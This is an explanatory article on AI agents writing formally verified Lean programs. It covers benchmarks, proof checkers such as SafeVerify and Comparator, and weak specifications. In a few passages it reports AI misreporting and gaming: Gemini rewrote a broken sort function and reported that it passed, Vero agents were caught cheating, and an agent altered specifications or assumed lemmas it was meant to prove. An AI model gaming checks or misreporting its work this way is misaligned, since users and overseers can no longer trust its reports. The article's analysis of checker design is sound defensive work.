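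The models had a lot of help. GasStationManager wrote the specification and the starter code, explained the workflow, held Sonnet back at the start, suggested the `omega` tactic and decided when to change models. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a blog post from the formal methods company Galois, describes a similar arrangement, in which Claude Code completed many complex proof steps alone but needed a human "project manager" for the whole formalization.

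GasStationManager also gave LeanTool a way to investigate a failed proof. The tool first tries to fill a `sorry` with a hammer, a tactic that searches for a proof automatically. If this fails, it applies the hammer to the negation of the goal. A proof of the negation shows that the goal is false, so the model should change its plan or its program. If both attempts fail, the result is inconclusive.

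### The type says nothing about speed

In its failed repair, Sonnet 3.7 had suggested calling minimax inside the alpha-beta function. GasStationManager rejected this because it defeats the purpose of the algorithm. The return type, however, would accept a function that does nothing else:

```lean
def slowAlphabeta (g : GameTree) (alpha beta : Int) :
    ABResult g alpha beta :=
  .value (minimax g) rfl
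```

This function computes the minimax value and returns it as exact. The proof is `rfl`, which shows that something equals itself. The function meets the specification on every input but never prunes. With 30 moves available at each turn and a search four turns deep, minimax examines 810,000 final positions. Alpha-beta pruning examines only about 1,800 if it tries the best moves first.

The function Sonnet and Opus finished does prune, since it returns `lb` as soon as it finds a move worth beta or more. But a user can learn this only by reading or timing the code, and the 2024 proposal was meant to make reading the code unnecessary.

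This is hard to fix by adding a condition about running time. In Lean's logic, two functions that always return the same outputs are equal, so no theorem about an ordinary function can distinguish a fast version from a slow one. The specification would have to apply to a program that counts its own steps, or one written for a formal model of a computer. *CSLib* (2026) introduces a Lean library for computer science that is meant to provide such models, along with algorithms with proofs of both correctness and complexity.

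### The July 2025 demo

On 15 July 2025 GasStationManager released an early version of the Provably-Correct Vibe Coding app, which combines these tools. The user writes a specification or picks a challenge from the Arena. The user also chooses the model and pays for it. The model works with LeanTool's help, and SafeVerify checks the result. Unlike the voting experiment, the app uses hard mode throughout.

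The app used LeanTool's simple feedback loop rather than a full coding assistant like the one that had completed alpha-beta pruning. GasStationManager listed Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Goose as possible replacements. He called the app a proof of concept that was still "quite a bit of distance" from safe, hallucination-free coding AI. One Zulip user liked the work and hoped that "one day foundation models will catch up".

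## How well models do by 2026, and what an accepted proof guarantees

Models caught up on small problems within a year of the demo. The published scores make the improvement look faster than it was, because the test conditions changed along with the models.

At the start of 2025, Quinn Dougherty and Ronak Mehta released FVAPPS, an early large collection of 4,715 Lean tasks that language models had translated from Python coding problems. Some tasks involve several functions that must work together. One requires the insert and remove operations of a heap, a structure that keeps its smallest or largest element easy to reach, and a proof that removing the elements one by one gives a sorted list. *A benchmark for vericoding* later tested nine models on the 4,006 FVAPPS tasks that passed its quality checks. GPT-5 solved 38%, and no other model solved more than 13%. The paper reports these scores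 separately because FVAPPS has weaker specifications, which allow more trivial solutions.

The team's own benchmark came out in September 2025 with 12,504 specifications in Lean, Dafny and Verus. Counting a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, they solved 27% of the 2,361 Lean tasks, 82% of the Dafny tasks and 44% of the Verus tasks. The best single model on Lean, GPT-5, solved 17.9%. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proving to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model has to find the proof steps. The team also suspected that models had trained on Lean mainly as a language for mathematics and had seen little code verification in it.

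### From 27% to 95%

In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, finished in May, Yao (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 Lean specifications from this benchmark, with up to 50 calls to the model for each.

The tasks were not the same mix. Yao kept three parts of the benchmark and dropped those whose specifications came from informal sources or were otherwise less reliable. One of the dropped parts, 603 tasks based on the documentation of the numerical library NumPy, had pulled the 2025 average down, since the nine models together solved under 8% of it. But the choice of tasks accounts for little of the difference, as the scores on Yao's 423 tasks show:

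| Models and setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nine models from 2025 together, original setup | about 31% |
| GPT-5 alone, original setup | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4, original setup with reasoning off | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning and library search, 10 calls | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning and library search, 50 calls | 95.0% |

GPT-5.4 barely beat GPT-5 in the original setup, which allowed five attempts. Each attempt began a new conversation containing only the last failed file and Lean's error messages. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the 2025 paper didn't record how much its models reasoned before answering.

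Yao then let the model reason, kept all its attempts in one conversation and gave it a search tool for Lean's mathematics library. Yao made these changes at the same time, so the scores don't show which mattered most. Extra submissions can't explain the jump to 60%, because over ten calls GPT-5.4 typically searched the library about 17 times and submitted a solution only three or four times.

The hardest tasks were 62 problems about arithmetic on very large numbers, of the kind used in cryptography. In one, the model must write a function that adds two numbers given as lists of binary digits, and prove that the value of the result equals the sum of the two input values. GPT-5.4 solved many more of these problems when it was allowed more calls, rising from 32% after 20 calls to 68% after 30 and 87% after 50. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini solved only 18% after 50 calls.

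Scores on Verina's 189 tasks vary just as widely with the setup. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an early result in which OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of them but completed only 4.9% of the proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 proved 15% of its programs correct in the restrictive test described earlier, and GPT-5.4 solved 96.3% of the tasks in Yao's test. For single functions of this size, then, a good model with enough calls and a search tool has mostly closed the gap between coding and proving.

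### Larger programs

Yao considered the benchmark nearly saturated and called for harder ones. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduced one in August. It has 43 Lean projects adapted from real software, including cryptographic protocols and distributed systems, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in all. In the hard-mode version, an agent has 90 minutes to write every function in a project and prove every specification.

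GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, though it was often still writing proofs when time ran out. On ten projects, every agent failed, even when given finished code that it only had to prove correct. Stronger models have come out since, so the best agents would probably score higher now.

GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Ye and colleagues counted a project only if every specification was proved, because an unproved one may conceal a bug. The missing proofs also tended to depend on one another. They relied on facts that hold across a whole project, which the agent had to discover and prove as shared lemmas. In the projects that agents completed, helper theorems made up nearly three quarters of the proof text.

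Vero also tests the idea that hard mode can be easier than verifying someone else's code, because the AI can choose a program that suits the proof. In five runs, the agent replaced a difficult reference algorithm with a simpler and less efficient one. It proved all 250 specifications in those runs, but only 201 when it had to use the reference code. But this freedom didn't help overall. Across all pairings of agent and project, 13 succeeded only when the agent wrote the code and 17 only when it received the code. Agents usually settled on a program early and kept struggling with the proof instead of changing the program, which might have made the proof easier.

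In *P³*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by having the model plan the program and the proof together before writing either. Their example is finding the largest number in a list. One program compares the first number with the maximum of the rest, and its proof follows the same steps. Another goes through the list, keeping track of the largest number so far. It is just as correct, but its proof needs a more general fact about what happens from any starting value, which isn't in the specification. Sketching the proof first reveals this extra work before the model settles on the second program.

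Joint planning raised the share of solved tasks by 5 to 11 percentage points over the better of two ordinary methods. It also beat a version in which the model planned only the program, so planning the program doesn't explain the whole gain.

The best score on Verina in these tests was 77%, well below Yao's 96%, but Li and colleagues had made the tasks harder by telling the model which algorithm or running time to aim for. Without that requirement, the model could submit an impractically slow program, as the alpha-beta specification would also have allowed. Lean did not check the requirement, which was written in English. On a new set of tasks from 108 real software libraries, the best score was 22%.

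### A short specification and a very long proof

In June 2026 a programmer presented a polygon-intersection program on Hacker News. An AI agent had written both the program and its proof in Lean. The programmer said the central requirement was one equation, `m1.interior ∩ m2.interior = result.interior`, which means that a point is inside the result exactly when it is inside both original shapes. The equation covers every case, including awkward ones that the algorithm has to handle, such as edges that overlap or only touch.

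*Formally verified 3D CSG*, by the same programmer, permute, later announced a version for three-dimensional shapes. A reviewer has to read 93 lines of specification and can ignore more than 1,000 lines of program and more than 60,000 lines of proof. This is close to what the 2024 essay proposed, although permute guided the agent through a series of milestones.

Two points in the discussion qualify the result. permute once saw what looked like holes in a finished shape. The cause was an overflow in the unverified code that converts the program's exact fractions into the rounded numbers a graphics card uses. Also, the 93-line specification saves effort only for people who can read it, and one reader joked that thousands of lines of sloppy code would be easier to understand.

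### What the checker compares

Nobody will read 60,000 lines of proof, so a great deal depends on the tool that accepts or rejects them. *SafeVerify* takes the compiled Lean files for the target and the submission, rechecks the contents of both with Lean's kernel, and compares them. The submission must match every name and type in the target, and it must leave unchanged any definition the target had already completed. Otherwise a solver could keep the theorem's wording but change what its terms mean. Proofs may use only Lean's three standard axioms. SafeVerify also rejects functions that Lean hasn't shown to terminate, because a function that runs forever can have the right type without ever returning an answer.

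SafeVerify can't always tell whether the code that will run is the code the proof describes, so the Arena website also scans the source text. SafeVerify doesn't control what a submission does to the computer during compilation either, so its documentation suggests compiling in a sandbox, which isolates the process from the rest of the machine.

Agents do sometimes cheat. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to complete in Vero's hard mode and proof-only tests, the grader rejected about 14% as cheating.

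The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, has built a checker called Comparator for the same need. Rute (2025) asked about it in *FRO's new verifier* in October 2025, before its release. Henrik Böving of the FRO explained that the tool trusts only the challenge file and assumes the solution file may be "arbitrarily evil". It compiles the solution in a sandbox, compares the theorem statements, checks the axioms against a list that the user chooses, and runs the kernel. Users can also add a second, independently written kernel.

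Böving designed the tool for final judgments and accepted that it would be slow. Checking one mathematical proof took about 20 seconds, which is a long time for reinforcement learning because it requires checking huge numbers of attempts. Rute also wanted a faster tool for training, but one as trustworthy as speed allowed, since models might otherwise learn to exploit weaknesses in Lean that nobody had noticed. GasStationManager's plan to train models on a checker's verdicts would face the same trade-off between speed and trustworthiness.

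Neither checker can detect whether the target file specifies the right thing. Böving said his tool's basic assumption was that the challenge file could be trusted, and Rute expected such files to often contain mistakes.

### The LessWrong criticism

The LessWrong post that criticized GasStationManager's proposal in January 2026 was largely about this kind of mistake. It was written by people who work on AI-written proofs and expect them to be useful. They complained that people treat formal code as if it couldn't be sloppy.

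A proof may establish the wrong statement. People often define a concept slightly wrong, which can make a theorem easy to prove but useless. An AI may also prove something about a simplified copy of a program and leave the bugs in the original. The writers once asked an early version of Gemini to test a sorting function they had deliberately broken. Gemini rewrote the function correctly, tested the new version and reported that it passed.

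The post also warns about unwanted assumptions. Its main example is the axiom of choice, which lets a proof use an object without giving a way to compute it, so someone who needed an algorithm might get a proof that doesn't provide one. This seems a minor danger in hard mode, because Lean won't compile an ordinary function that depends on the axiom for its answer, and using the axiom in a proof about a working program does no harm. Assumptions in the theorem itself are more worrying. For example, a theorem that assumes a program terminates doesn't apply to a program that runs forever.

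Finally, a proof may not cover the whole system. A program that controls a nuclear reactor depends on a compiler, a chip and the physics of the reactor. A specification that formally described all of these would be enormous, and people would have to review it.

A commenter replied that the post had overlooked the most obvious option, writing the software in Lean from the start. Developers then don't have to show that a Lean copy matches a Python original, though they still have to trust Lean's compiler. This answers the objection about unfaithful copies well, and GasStationManager had proposed it all along. It doesn't help if the specification is wrong or assumes too much, and it doesn't address problems with the hardware or the physics. Someone else in the discussion agreed in principle but expected most people who code with AI to stay with Python and TypeScript, which they know better and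 the models are better at.

Another commenter argued that Lean is open to cheating because its developers hadn't made preventing it a priority, and saw no fundamental difficulty in fixing the problem. Comparator is some evidence for that view.

### Two faults found through lean-zip

The program lean-zip, an implementation of the widely used compression library zlib, shows where such gaps appear in practice. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean, along with proofs. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

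The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked a program that Lean had proved correct. The agent used fuzzing, running the program on enormous numbers of odd inputs to try to make it fail. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early.

In about 105 million fuzzing runs, Claude found no memory faults in the verified code. That is a good result, but this kind of fuzzing detects crashes and memory errors and would usually miss a wrong answer. Lean also protects ordinary code against many memory errors even without proofs, so the absence of faults is probably due as much to the language as to the proofs.

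One crash was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. The code used the size listed in a file's header without comparing it with the file's real size, so a 156-byte file whose header listed a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory. This code has the `IO` type because it reads from files. GasStationManager had hoped that such parts could be small enough to review by hand, but the missing size comparison was easy to overlook.

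The more serious fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requested an extremely large array, the runtime could reserve far too little memory and then write past the end of it. Proofs about Lean programs assume the runtime is correct, so no proof about lean-zip could have caught this bug, and writing the software in Lean from the start wouldn't have avoided it. The blogger reported the bug, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

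Claude didn't test the specification, but the theorem about compressing and decompressing is fairly weak by itself. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip compressed, and an attacker would send something else. lean-zip has other proofs, about parts of the compression format, and a reader would have to consider all the proofs together to know what the project guarantees.

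### Writing and testing specifications

In September, Spiwack tried the whole procedure on a small SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true (*Are we formal proofs yet?*, 2026). He has a doctorate in the field. He wrote the specifications and had an AI agent write almost all the code and every proof in Rocq, a proof assistant older than Lean.

The work went much faster than writing a program and its proof by hand, but Spiwack thought he would have finished sooner by writing just the program. The solver's specification was simple, but proving it required an invariant of about 50 lines (a condition that stays true while the program runs). He got the invariant wrong at first and left parts out, and each correction meant another long wait for the agent. He also had to read the code carefully, because the specifications didn't cover how the algorithm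 worked and the agent often wrote slow code. He concluded that tight specifications were not a very good or efficient way to program when an AI writes most of the code.

This was one small project, as Spiwack pointed out, and some of the problems were avoidable. The agent sometimes altered a specification or assumed a lemma it was supposed to prove. A checker like SafeVerify would catch both, if the specification is in a separate file the agent can't change. In hard mode the AI could also look for the invariant itself, since a user needs to read only the final specification. Two other problems are harder to dismiss. The code was slow, and Spiwack couldn't write a useful specification for the solver's input parser or its command line.

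Specialists make mistakes in specifications too. The vericoding team inspected a sample of its successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. More than half of Yao's 423 tasks are machine translations from the same collection, so some of the 95% may satisfy specifications that don't match the intended problems.

Li and colleagues tested each specification for their library tasks in two ways. They ran the original library on test inputs and required the specification to accept every output. Then they changed the library's behaviour in small ways and checked whether the specification rejected the new outputs, a step FormalizeWithTest lacked. The final specifications rejected 98.6% of the altered programs. This is encouraging, but the method can find only weaknesses that the chosen changes and test inputs reveal,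 and it treats the original library's behaviour as correct.

Vero lets agents report faults by submitting a machine-checked proof that no program could meet a specification, or that several specifications contradict one another. Such proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed while preparing the benchmark.

They can't expose a specification that asks for too little, because many programs satisfy it. One example in Vero is a small bank where a new account must have a balance of zero. On its own, that requirement would allow a program that empties every other account whenever someone opens a new one. An agent could prove such a program correct, and SafeVerify and Comparator would both accept the proof.
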